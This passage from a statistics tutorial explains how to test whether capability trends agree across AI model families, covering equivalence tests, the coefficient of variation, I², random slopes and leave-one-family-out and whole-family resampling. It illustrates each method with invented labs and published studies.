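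Real model families rarely have matching capability scores. The general form of the test fits the regression twice, once with a common slope and once with separate slopes, and checks how much the separate slopes reduce the sum of squared residuals. In this example the sum falls from 110 to 90, which again gives F = (20 / 2) / (90 / 9) = 1.0. A reader who has only the published slopes and standard errors can use the statistic Q, which Weaver and Wuensch also describe. Q is the sum of the slopes' squared distances from their weighted mean, each divided by that slope's squared standard error. Here Q is 2 and p is about 0.37.

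Takeshita and colleagues applied their method to data from five laboratories that had given rats four doses of a nanomaterial and measured an enzyme in fluid from the lungs. The slopes ranged from 0.82 to 1.43 and differed significantly (F = 2.82). The test of equal intercepts had an F of 227. So the enzyme rose with dose in every laboratory, at somewhat different rates and from very different starting levels. The study had 20 measurements from each laboratory, enough to detect a difference in slopes that a study with five models per family would probably miss.

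Their method also treats the laboratories as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much the true slopes vary across that population. The fitted slopes for labs A, B and C have a coefficient of variation of 17%, but noise alone would be expected to produce that much scatter, so the estimate is exactly zero. Three slopes are too few to conclude from this that the true slopes are identical.

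### Why a non-significant test does not show equal slopes

The data are compatible with equal slopes (p = 0.41) but also with large differences, so the test is not evidence that the labs agree. At the upper end of the 95% interval, lab C's slope exceeds lab B's by 5.2 percentage points per unit of capability, which would change the gap between the labs by 21 points over the four units in the study. With standard errors this large, two slopes must differ by 3.2 points per unit, more than half the average slope, for the difference to be significant.

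The error of treating a non-significant test as evidence of equal slopes is common in other fields. Takeshita and colleagues describe the laboratories' slopes for a second outcome, total protein, as homogeneous after a non-significant test (F = 1.74, p ≈ 0.15). *Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes* adopts the error as a rule, counting two lines as parallel unless the test statistic exceeds 1.96. Under that rule, model families with different slopes are more likely to count as parallel when fewer models are tested.

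Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) word a similar result more carefully in *INCLUDE-2.0*. They tested whether the gap between models' accuracy in English and in other languages is smaller for larger models. The estimated gap shrank slightly with model size, but the interval for that trend included zero. They conclude that there is no reliable evidence that the gap narrows, which leaves open the possibility that it does.

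### Testing for equivalence

To show that slopes are similar, a researcher has to rule out differences large enough to matter. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing, which tests whether the difference is smaller than a threshold called the margin. Suppose the researcher sets the margin for labs A, B and C in advance at 1.5 points per unit of capability, or 6 points over the whole range.

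The procedure then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. The null hypothesis is a true difference of −1.5 or lower in the first test, and +1.5 or higher in the second. For labs C and B, the first test rejects its null hypothesis, because t = (2.0 + 1.5) / 1.41 = 2.5, which is above the critical value of 1.83. The second test does not, because t = (2.0 − 1.5) / 1.41 = 0.35, and rejection requires a t of −1.83 or lower.

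Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same decision more quickly. The level is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. The interval here, −0.6 to 4.6, includes zero and extends well beyond 1.5, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, lists four possible outcomes when a study tests for both a difference and equivalence. The first row below is the comparison between labs C and B, and the other rows are invented results with the same margin and degrees of freedom.

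| Slope difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.41 | −1.2 to 5.2 | −0.6 to 4.6 | Undetermined |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.9 to 1.3 | −0.7 to 1.1 | Equivalent |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 to 6.3 | 2.2 to 5.8 | Different |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 | Different, but equivalent within the margin |

Both results in the last row can be true, because a precise study can detect a real difference and also show that it is too small to matter.

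Showing that two slopes are equivalent takes a lot of data. Even if labs B and C had identical true slopes, each would need about 38 models over the same capability range for an 80% chance of showing equivalence with this margin. GPT, the largest family in Parikh's census, has 16. Five models per lab spread over about three times the range would give similar precision, provided the trend stayed straight. The result for most comparisons of model families will probably be "undetermined".

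A wider margin makes equivalence easier to show, and with a margin of 5 the same two labs would pass. So the margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the results. Tomek and colleagues give the example of drug testing, where two versions of a drug count as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average measurements lies between 0.80 and 1.25. A ratio may also suit slopes when no number of points is a natural threshold, but it becomes unstable if one slope is close to zero.

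### Choosing a comparison after seeing the slopes

Labs B and C stand out only because their slopes were the furthest apart. If all three labs had the same true slope and each estimate had a standard error of 1, the largest of the three differences would average 1.7, only slightly less than the observed 2.0. Testing each pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive in about 11% of such studies.

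Tukey's method corrects for this by widening the intervals to account for every pair being compared. The interval for labs B and C becomes −1.9 to 5.9. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses the same adjustment to compare five ways of pressuring a model into changing its answer. *Moderation with a latent class variable* describes another approach, in which researchers test all the slopes together and compare pairs only if that test is significant. For labs A, B and C, the F of 1.0 is not significant, so no pairs would be compared. Researchers who care about one particular pair can also name it in advance and use the ordinary interval.

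Equivalence testing does not need this correction if the claim is that all the families agree. Every pair must then pass the test, so picking out the pair with the largest difference only makes the claim harder to support.

Removing a family after seeing the results raises the same concern. In Parikh's census, the correlation between release order and unusual answers strengthened from −0.27 to −0.42 when the Claude models were removed. Parikh decided to remove them after seeing the data, and therefore labels that analysis exploratory.

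### Percentage points, log-odds and correlations

Whether two slopes are equal can depend on the scale used for the outcome. Suppose two labs each have three models, with capability scores of 1, 2 and 3. A behaviour rises from 5% to 10% to 15% across the first lab's models and from 45% to 50% to 55% across the second's. Both slopes are 5 percentage points per unit of capability, even though the behaviour triples at the first lab and grows by less than a quarter at the second. In log-odds, the slopes are 0.60 and 0.20 per unit.

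*Classification of Companion Diagnostics* gives a similar example from medicine, in which a drug raises the response rate from 50% to 65% in one group and from 75% to 90% in another. The gain is 15 percentage points in both, but the odds of responding are multiplied by 1.86 in the first group and by 3.00 in the second. When an effect exists, groups that show the same effect on one scale usually differ on the other. A claim of equal slopes therefore needs a unit, and percentage points suit a question about how many conversations a behaviour will affect.

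If a behaviour becomes steadily more common with capability at one lab and steadily rarer at another, the two slopes will have opposite signs whether the behaviour is measured as a rate or in log-odds. Agreement in sign is therefore more robust to the choice of scale than agreement in slope.

Similar correlations are not evidence of similar slopes either. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, and a slope measures how steep the line is. The two are related by

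correlation = slope × (standard deviation of capability / standard deviation of outcome)

If every outcome at one lab were half as large, the slope would halve and the correlation would not change. In the three-lab data the correlations are nearly equal (0.96, 0.94 and 0.97), although lab C's slope is 40% steeper than lab B's. The group with the higher correlation can even have the shallower slope. In data that Weaver and Wuensch use on the heights and weights of fathers in California, the correlation was higher in Burbank than in Glendora (0.63 against 0.59), but the slope was lower (4.2 pounds per inch against 5.7).

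This limits what we can learn from studies that report only correlations. *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) reports rank correlations of −0.64 to −0.69 between a capability index and how often models give way to users who push them. More capable models tend to give way less often, but a rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can't show how many percentage points the rate falls for each point on the index.

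## The coefficient of variation and other measures of spread

A study of ten families would have 45 pairwise slope differences to report. The coefficient of variation (CV) instead summarises the spread of the slopes in one number, their standard deviation divided by the absolute value of their mean. The CV has no unit, so researchers can use it to compare, for example, the spread in refusal trends with the spread in mathematics trends. With only three families, however, the CV is very uncertain.

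### The CV of three slopes

The invented labs A, B and C had estimated slopes of 6, 5 and 7 percentage points per unit of capability. The mean is 6, so

standard deviation = √{[(6 − 6)² + (5 − 6)² + (7 − 6)²] / (3 − 1)} = 1

CV = 1 / 6 ≈ 17%

Dividing by n − 1, here 2, treats the three labs as a sample and estimates the spread among labs in general. Dividing by n describes only these three, and gives a standard deviation of 0.82 and a CV of 14%. R's standard deviation function divides by n − 1, while NumPy's divides by n by default. Using n instead of n − 1 lowers the CV by 18% with three labs but by only about 3% with twenty, so a study of three labs should state which it used.

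Each slope has a standard error of 1, so we would expect noise alone to produce a CV of about 17% (see the previous section), and the labs' true slopes may differ by less than that. Noise inflates the CV in every study, and inflates it more when the study tests fewer models per lab. Two studies of the same labs could report different CVs just because one tested five models per lab and the other tested ten.

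### When a CV means something

*On the use of the coefficient of variation* (Pélabon, Hilde and colleagues, 2020) explains to biologists which measurements allow a meaningful CV. Dividing by the mean makes sense only if zero is not an arbitrary point on the scale. This is true of mass and length but not of calendar dates or pH.

The CV is also unsuitable for the ECI, because the zero of the ECI scale is arbitrary. In October 2026, the leading OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models scored 169, 169 and 166, which gives a CV of 1.0%. If Epoch AI had placed the zero 160 points higher, the same models would have scored 9, 9 and 6, and the CV would have been 22%.

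Slopes avoid this problem because they don't depend on where the zero of the index lies, and a change of unit cancels when we divide by the mean. A slope of zero always means that the outcome does not change with capability.

Rates have a true zero, but their CVs can still mislead. Suppose three labs' models misbehave in 1%, 2% and 3% of conversations, which gives a CV of 50%. Reporting the same results as good behaviour, in 99%, 98% and 97% of conversations, gives a CV of about 1%. The slopes are again safer, because measuring good behaviour instead of bad only reverses their signs and leaves their CV unchanged.

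The CV of slopes depends on whether the outcome is in percentage points or log-odds. In an earlier example, two labs had the same slope in percentage points, which gives a CV of zero, but slopes of 0.60 and 0.20 in log-odds, which give a CV of 71%.

A CV calculated from the outcomes of one family's models is a different quantity and a poor substitute for a slope. Pélabon and colleagues object to the equivalent practice in biology, where researchers use the CV of a trait, such as plant height, to compare how strongly it responds to different environments. That CV depends on the range of conditions the experiment covered. For example, Lab A's five models have a slope of 6, and their outcomes have a CV of 31%. Its three weakest models have the same slope but a CV of 25%, because they cover a narrower range of capability.

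### Weak trends and mixed signs

The CV also depends on the strength of the average trend, as these invented slopes show.

| Slopes at three labs | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1, −0.9, 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,000% |
| 12, 1, 1 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 136% |
| 9, 8, −1 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 103% |

The slopes are equally far apart in the first three rows, so the gaps between labs widen equally fast. The CV rises from 17% to 1,000% only because the average trend gets weaker. *On ratio measures of population heterogeneity for meta-analyses* (2020) gives the same warning about medical studies, where average effects are often close to zero.

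The CV also does not reliably show whether slopes agree in sign. Slopes of 12, 1 and 1 are all positive but have a higher CV than slopes of 9, 8 and −1, where the behaviour becomes rarer at one lab. If a claim is only about the direction of a trend, listing the slopes is more informative than any measure of their spread.

*Extending the coefficient of variation for measuring heterogeneity following a meta-regression* (2021) describes two alternatives that stay bounded when the mean is close to zero. One is the standard deviation divided by the sum of the standard deviation and the absolute mean, which always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.14 for the slopes of 6, 5 and 7, and 0.91 for the slopes with a mean of 0.1. A value near 1 still doesn't distinguish between labs with strong trends in opposite directions and labs with hardly any trends.

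Another option is the ratio of the largest slope to the smallest, which is 1.4 for labs A, B and C. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) estimates how many points each lab's models gain on the science benchmark GPQA for every point they gain on a software engineering benchmark. The slopes range from 0.23 for DeepSeek to 1.15 for Google, a fivefold difference. The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends on only two labs, tends to grow as a study adds labs, and becomes very large when the smallest slope is close to zero.

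### What counts as a low CV

There is no generally accepted CV below which model families count as agreeing, though some studies set a cutoff for their own purposes. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of long research and engineering tasks, ran 11 models three times on each task and treated a CV of 0.40 or more between runs as high variance. For the four high-variance models, the best and worst runs on a task differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a single run was unreliable. This is a sensible reason to repeat runs, but it does not show how similar the slopes of different labs should be. Three of the four weakest models had high variance, perhaps partly because dividing by a low average score raises the CV.

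In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models from six families answer a questionnaire on moral values while playing each of 100 characters, and repeated every question ten times. They measured moral robustness, which is how consistently a model answers when it plays the same character again, and moral susceptibility, which is how much its answers change from one character to another. Across the 15 models, the CV was about 152% for robustness and about 13% for susceptibility.

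These CVs describe levels in individual models, so they are not evidence about whether trends agree across families. Part of the contrast also comes from how Costa and colleagues define robustness, as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated answers. On that scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores about 108 and the least robust models about 3.3. The standard deviations run from about 0.01 to 0.30. Their CV would be lower because the Claude models would be close to zero instead of far above all the others.

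Costa and colleagues separately tested how much of the variation lies between families. Family accounted for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. It accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which was not significant (p = 0.137), since assigning 15 models to six groups at random would account for 36% on average. The only Claude models were Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, so the study can't show whether robustness is a lasting feature of Anthropic's models or only of one generation.

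### One set of slopes with two CVs

The way a study expresses its slopes can change the CV several times over. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect, for example, a false statement. They trained these probes on 20 models with public weights and measured each probe's error on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. Within each family, the error followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

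error = A × N^(−α)

Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the error by 2^(−α). The table gives Wu and Wei's results for detecting false statements with a million training examples. They do not report the reductions or the CVs, which are calculated here from their figures.

| Family | Sizes tested | Error multiplier per doubling | Reduction per doubling | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 24% | 0.405 |
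| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.79 | 21% | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 14% | 0.216 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.89 | 11% | 0.174 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.93 | 7% | 0.104 |
| **CV** | | **8%** | **46%** | **49%** |

The multipliers have a low CV because the CV divides the standard deviation by the mean, and a multiplier is 1, not 0, when size makes no difference. Subtracting each multiplier from 1 gives the reduction per doubling, which has the same standard deviation but a much smaller mean, so the CV rises from 8% to 46%. The exponent, like the reduction, is 0 when there is no trend, and its CV is similar. Each doubling cuts the error more than three times as much in Qwen3.5 as in Ministral-3, a difference that a reader who saw only the 8% might miss.

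Two scales can give different CVs even when both have a proper zero. Pélabon and colleagues point out that the volumes of objects can have a CV up to three times that of their lengths. Success rates on tasks with several steps behave similarly. If three labs' models complete each step 80%, 85% and 90% of the time, the CV is 6%. On a task that requires three such steps, their success rates are 51%, 61% and 73%, and the CV is 18%.

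The 49% may also overstate how much the families differ, because several cover a narrow range of sizes. Wu and Wei tested this with Qwen2.5, whose seven sizes run from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Fitting the power law to only two neighbouring sizes gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57, a wider range than across the five families. With four neighbouring sizes, the range narrowed to 0.17 to 0.25. The exponents for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 lie within Qwen2.5's range over similarly narrow spans, so their flatter trends may not reflect real differences between families. The trends for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 are steeper than Qwen2.5's over any comparable span.

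Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 also come from the same developer, Alibaba, and would be two generations of one family if families were defined by developer. Their exponents differ by nearly a factor of two, so some of the apparent spread between families is a change within one company's models.

### Separating real differences from noise

Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, has several measures of spread that account for sampling error. Each family's slope can serve as one study's result.

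The statistic Q from the previous section, known as Cochran's Q, compares the spread among the slopes with their standard errors. If the true slopes are equal, Q should be about equal to its degrees of freedom, the number of families minus one. I² turns this into the estimated share of the variance among the slopes that comes from real differences:

I² = 1 − (degrees of freedom / Q), or zero if that is negative

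For labs A, B and C, Q is 2 with 2 degrees of freedom, so I² is zero.

The between-family variance, usually written τ², measures how much the true slopes vary. When the standard errors are equal, a simple estimate of τ² is the observed variance minus the squared standard error, here 1 − 1 = 0. The square root, τ, is in the same units as the slopes, and dividing it by the absolute mean slope gives a CV with the estimated noise removed. The next table keeps the slopes at 6, 5 and 7 and changes only their standard errors.

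| Standard error of each slope | Observed CV | Q | I² | τ | τ / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 8 | 75% | 0.87 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 32 | 94% | 0.97 | 16% |

I² depends on the precision of the estimates as well as the size of the differences, though it is often mistaken for a measure of size alone. When the standard error falls from 0.5 to 0.25, I² rises from 75% to 94%, but τ barely changes. I² can be high in a very precise study whose differences are too small to matter, or low in an imprecise study whose differences are large. *Extending the coefficient of variation* therefore suggests the CV based on τ as a complement to I².

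Wu and Wei's exponents show how much I² depends on which errors are counted. Their confidence intervals reflect only the variation from retraining the probes with different random seeds, and standard errors derived from them give an I² of about 97%. For Qwen2.5, that standard error is about 0.006, but the one calculated from the scatter of the seven models around the line is 0.02, about three times as large. Tripling all five standard errors would lower I² to about 76%, while τ would fall only from 0.12 to 0.10.

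None of these measures works well with three families. Suppose the true slopes varied among labs with a standard deviation of 2, a third of the average slope, and each estimate had a standard error of 1. A test based on Q would detect the variation in only about 55% of such studies. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* (von Hippel, 2015) shows that I² is biased as well as imprecise. With seven studies and no real differences between them, I² averages 12% instead of zero, because it can't be negative and so chance can only raise it.

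I² always lies between 0 and 1, so it has an average even with three studies, where von Hippel treats the bias as undefined because the formula has no value. Calculated directly, that average is about 15% when three labs have identical slopes. In that case, I² would be zero in 63% of studies and at least 50% in about 14%. If real differences accounted for half of the variance, it would still be zero in 39%. A study of three labs should therefore report the slopes with their standard errors and treat I² as a rough description at most.

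### Random slopes

A random-slopes model estimates the average trend and the variation around it in one regression:

outcome = (a + a(family)) + (b + b(family)) × capability + error

Here b is the average slope, and b(family) is one family's departure from it. The model assumes these departures are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Separate regressions estimate each family's slope from its own models alone, whereas a random-slopes model pulls uncertain slopes towards the average. With a standard error of 0.5 and a τ of 0.87, the slopes of 5 and 7 would move a quarter of the way to the mean, to 5.25 and 6.75. With a standard error of 1, the estimate of τ is zero and all three labs would get a slope of 6, which again is not evidence that they agree.

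In the multilingual accuracy study described earlier, Romanou and colleagues gave each family its own random intercept and random slope on the logarithm of model size. They also included random intercepts for languages and individual questions. Some questions are harder than others for every model, so treating all answers as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

Random slopes are not always worth the extra complexity. *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) used simulations to test how well mixed-effects models predict results in new groups, such as a hospital not in the original data. When the true slopes varied only slightly, a model with random intercepts alone predicted nearly as well. When they varied more, random slopes helped, partly by giving a better estimate of the average trend. For a lab with no tested models,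 the regression can only predict from the average trend, because the lab's departure from it is unknown.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) fitted random slopes to a much larger data set of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They estimated how benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of model size, and let that slope vary with the benchmark, the account that submitted the model, the model's architecture and generation, and how its makers had tuned it. The CV of the slopes was 0.944, so the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average slope. They conclude that a single average trend would be misleading.

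The CV of 0.944 is not a CV across developers. Differences between benchmarks explain 30% of the variance in slopes, differences between submitters explain 17%, architecture explains 13% and tuning explains 3%. The rest comes from combinations of these factors. Because standard deviation is the square root of variance, architecture alone would give a CV of about √0.13 × 0.944 = 0.34. Architecture is the closest of the four factors to a model family, although many of the leaderboard's entries are modified copies of a few base models.

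The choice of outcome made an even larger difference. Hardy and colleagues also estimated a general ability underlying all six benchmarks and fitted its trend with model size, controlling for tuning and submitting account. They define a slope's reliability as its square divided by the sum of its square and the variance of the slopes. They report a reliability of 0.97 for general ability, which corresponds to a CV of about 18%, and the equivalent for the raw scores was 0.53. They caution that the two figures are not directly exchangeable, since they measure stability under different conditions, but the gap suggests that much of the variation in the raw slopes comes from individual benchmarks rather than from general ability.

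### Predicting a fourth lab

A claim about language models in general should also hold for labs outside the study. If estimated slopes are normally distributed across labs, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation, based on three labs, runs from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed value. For labs A, B and C, that is 0.52 to 6.3 percentage points per unit of capability, including sampling error. Sampling error alone accounts for a standard deviation of 1, so the true slopes might not vary at all, or their standard deviation might be larger than the average slope.

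The estimated slope of a fourth lab, measured as precisely as the others, should fall with 95% probability within

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n) = 6 ± 4.30 × 1 × √(4/3) = 6 ± 5.0

or between about 1 and 11. The multiplier of 4.30 is so large because three labs leave only 2 degrees of freedom. The next table shows how both intervals would narrow if a study had more labs but found the same mean and standard deviation.

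| Labs | 95% interval for the standard deviation (multiple of observed) | 95% prediction for a new lab's estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 1.0 to 11.0 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.0 to 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 3.6 to 8.4 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 3.9 to 8.1 |

Increasing the number of labs from three to five narrows the prediction interval more than increasing it from five to twenty. Testing more models from the same three labs would make each slope more precise but leave the degrees of freedom at 2.

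Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, run into the same limit in a more elaborate model. They treat benchmark scores as the product of a few underlying skills, such as mathematics and instruction following, and model the skills as

skills = family effect + β × (model size, training data)

The family effect lets one family be better than another at the same size. The coefficients β are the same for every family, so the model assumes that slopes in underlying skill agree and can't be used to test whether they do. Cai and colleagues chose shared coefficients partly because an earlier approach that used a separate coefficient for each family on each benchmark fitted poorly and predicted weakly.

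Cai and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on the true values as the number of families grows, with the number of models per family and the number of benchmarks held fixed. The proof therefore gives no assurance that estimates from three families are accurate, however many models each family contains. They also describe families as a working grouping rather than a random sample from all possible families. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not a random sample either, because researchers choose them for being leading labs. The prediction of 1 to 11 assumes that a fourth lab comes from the same distribution as the first three, which may not be true of a smaller company with different data and training methods.

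## Leaving out and resampling families

A trend estimated from several families may come mostly from one of them, and this isn't obvious from a combined slope or a measure of spread. Three procedures test for it by repeating the analysis on altered sets of models.

| Procedure | Models in each repetition | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-family-out | All models except one family's | A result that depends on one developer |
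| Family-balanced resampling | Equal numbers from each family, chosen at random | A result that depends on which models represent each family, or on one family having many |
| Whole-family resampling | Families drawn at random with replacement, each with all its models | How much the result might change with other developers |

### Leaving out one family at a time

To leave out a family, a researcher removes all its models, repeats the whole analysis, then restores them and does the same for the next family. If labs A, B and C have slopes of 6, 5 and 7, the common slope is 6. It stays at 6 without lab A, rises to 6.5 without lab B and falls to 5.5 without lab C, so no single lab determines the result. If the slopes were 12, 1 and 1, removing the first lab would lower the common slope from 4.7 to 1.

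A researcher who leaves out one family at a time can miss a family that goes against the trend. If the slopes for three labs are 9, 8 and −1, the average is positive whichever lab the researcher removes (3.5, 4 or 8.5), even though the behaviour becomes rarer at the third lab.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) tests whether models' scores on translated benchmarks predict their scores on tests originally written in the same language. It covered 29 models from 17 families and repeated the analysis with each family left out in turn. Four relationships stayed positive and significant in all 17 exclusions. A fifth, for a Danish citizenship test, lost significance when Cohere's models (p = 0.110), Llama (p = 0.072) or Qwen (p = 0.096) were left out separately. But each exclusion removed up to four models, which tends to raise p-values even if the excluded family is typical. The change in the estimate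 is therefore a better guide to a family's influence than the change in significance. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to analysing grouped data, recommends reporting the estimate from every exclusion in a table or histogram.

### A gain on hard problems that depends on OpenAI

In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer models have improved more on hard problems than their general progress would predict. In data from the evaluation organisation METR, success rates on tasks that take people more than four hours rose by 0.3 percentage points a year before September 2024 and by 21 points a year afterwards. Progress on the shortest tasks stalled, but models already did well on these and had little room to improve. Meng and colleagues could reproduce most of this pattern by assuming that each model has a single ability, which rises over time, but this assumption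 predicted a rise of only 12.9 points a year on the longest tasks.

To find out whether a real difference remained, they turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models answer without agent software. They had results for 66 models from 11 families on 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They first estimated each model's ability, θ, from the easy and medium problems alone. Then they held θ fixed and fitted this equation to the 350 hard problems:

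log-odds of solving a problem = θ + c + δ × post

Here c measures how easy the problem is, and post is 1 for models released since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and 0 for earlier ones. If δ is zero, newer models do exactly as well on hard problems as their other results predict.

The estimate of δ was +0.45. In simulations, the method slightly overstated the effect, and correcting for this gave +0.40, enough to raise the share of hard problems solved from about 18% to 25%. The equation assumes that ability matters as much on hard problems as on the others. Meng and colleagues estimate that it matters somewhat less, which would raise the corrected δ to +0.74, so +0.40 is cautious.

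They then left out each of the 11 families in turn. OpenAI had the most models, with 18, followed by Google with 12, Alibaba's Qwen with ten, and Anthropic and DeepSeek with eight each. NVIDIA had three, Mistral and Moonshot had two each, and Meta, xAI and LG had one each. The uncorrected estimate fell from +0.45 to +0.15 when OpenAI was left out, but stayed between +0.44 and +0.55 when any other family was.

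The effect stays positive whichever provider is left out, but it falls by two-thirds, to +0.15, without OpenAI. Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the effect does not depend on any single provider therefore holds only for its sign. Their correction for bias would reduce the +0.15 to about +0.08.

OpenAI's influence does not come from counting the same model several times. Nine of its 18 entries are o1, o3-mini and o4-mini, each at three reasoning settings. But treating all of a model's settings as one unit, for every developer, lowered the overall estimate only to +0.44.

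### Changes within families and changes in the panel

Removing OpenAI also changes which models the newer ones are compared with. Only 14 of the 66 models date from before September 2024, and six of those are OpenAI's. Removing them leaves three DeepSeek coding models, two Claude models, two Mistral models and one Qwen model in the earlier group. The estimate could therefore fall even if OpenAI's models had improved no more on hard problems than other developers' models.

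Meng and colleagues separated the two explanations by giving each family its own intercept, which compares a developer's later models only with its own earlier ones. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen contribute to this comparison, because only they have models from both before and after September 2024. All 12 Google models are from the later period, so Google's intercept absorbs any advantage they have on hard problems.

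| Analysis | δ | δ corrected for bias |
|---|---|---|
| All models, no family intercepts | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| All models, with family intercepts | +0.62 | +0.52 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen only, with family intercepts | +0.77 | +0.56 |
| Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen only, with family intercepts | +0.25 | +0.19 |

The effect is larger with family intercepts than without them, so the mix of developers did not create it. Meng and colleagues also infer that most of the drop after removing OpenAI comes from the changed mix, but the last two rows make this doubtful. Both compare models within families, yet removing OpenAI still lowers the corrected estimate by about two-thirds, from +0.56 to +0.19 (95% interval −0.10 to +0.51). OpenAI's models probably gained more on hard problems than those of the other three developers.

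This is weak evidence that the gain holds across OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The gain is clear only when OpenAI's models are included, the design can't test for it within Google's line of models, and the result for Claude is combined with the results for two Chinese developers' models.

### Giving each family equal weight

A family with many models can dominate a trend even if its models are unlike those of other families. Suppose three labs have slopes of 12, 1 and 1 over the same range of capability, and the first contributes 15 models while the others contribute five each. The common slope is then 7.6, compared with 4.7 if every lab counts equally.

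Family-balanced resampling corrects for this by drawing the same number of models from each family, fitting the trend, and repeating both steps many times. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, used it to test whether different developers' models are giving increasingly similar answers to creative prompts. They tested 68 models from 12 developers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The prompts came from the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for original uses for ten everyday objects, and Infinity-Chat100, a set of 100 open-ended requests from real users.

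They converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between two models' answers to the same prompt. A distance of zero means the vectors point in the same direction, and larger distances mean the answers differ more in meaning. They compared only models from different developers and sorted the models into nine successive release periods.

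In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew one model per family from each period in which that family had models. They then calculated the distances between the chosen models within each period and regressed those distances on the period number (1 to 9).

| Prompts | Median slope per period | Change from first period to last |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | −0.01385 | −0.11, from about 0.50 |
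| Infinity-Chat100 | −0.00167 | −0.01, from about 0.34 |

All 1,000 slopes were negative for both sets of prompts, so the direction of the trend does not depend on which model represents a family. The negative slopes mean that answers became more alike on average, by about a fifth on the Alternate Uses Task but only about 4% on the users' requests.

However, the 1,000 negative slopes are not independent evidence, because every repetition uses the same 12 families. Where a family has only one model in a period, that model appears every time. The resampling intervals reflect the choice of models within these families and give little indication of what the results would be for a different set of developers.

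The set of families also changes over time as more developers enter the market. Suppose three labs' answers are all 0.50 apart, and a fourth lab then releases a model whose answers are 0.20 from each of theirs. The average distance falls from 0.50 to 0.35, even though nothing has changed at the first three labs. A new lab's answers could be this close to the others' because it trained on their outputs, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for such distillation or for shared training data. Giving each pair of families its own intercept would show whether the original developers have converged.

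Weighting is a simpler way to balance families than resampling. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) compared 15 algorithms that predict how individual people will rate a text. They divided each algorithm's weight by the number of algorithms in its family, so that families with many variants did not count for more. Weighting gives a single estimate, whereas resampling also shows how much the estimate depends on the models chosen.

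### Resampling whole families

Models from one developer often share data and methods, so ten of them may provide much less evidence than ten models from different developers. In the extreme case, *Cluster-Robust Inference* points out, a group whose members are perfectly correlated is effectively one observation. Whole-family resampling allows for this by drawing families instead of models. In a study of 11 families, the researcher draws 11 at random with replacement, keeping all the models in each, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then refits the trend, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the estimates as the confidence interval.

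*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 models from 23 families with people on text versions of 13 psychological tests. In one test, the task is to say whether a letter matches the one two places earlier. The rate of wrongly reporting a match on ordinary non-matching letters was 25.7 percentage points higher for models than for people. Resampling whole families 5,000 times gave an interval of 15.9 to 34.1 points, and leaving out any one family gave estimates between 22.6 and 26.9. No single family therefore accounts for the difference, but the study covered only models with public weights, which excluded Claude and Gemini.

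In *CurveShift*, the conclusion depends on what is resampled. The interval for δ was +0.16 to +0.67 when Meng and colleagues resampled problems and +0.09 to +0.60 when they resampled models. It widened to −0.25 to +0.73 when they resampled families, though this interval, unlike the other two, was not corrected for bias. The evidence supports a gain on new problems and for new models from much the same developers, but it is too weak to support one for models from a new developer.

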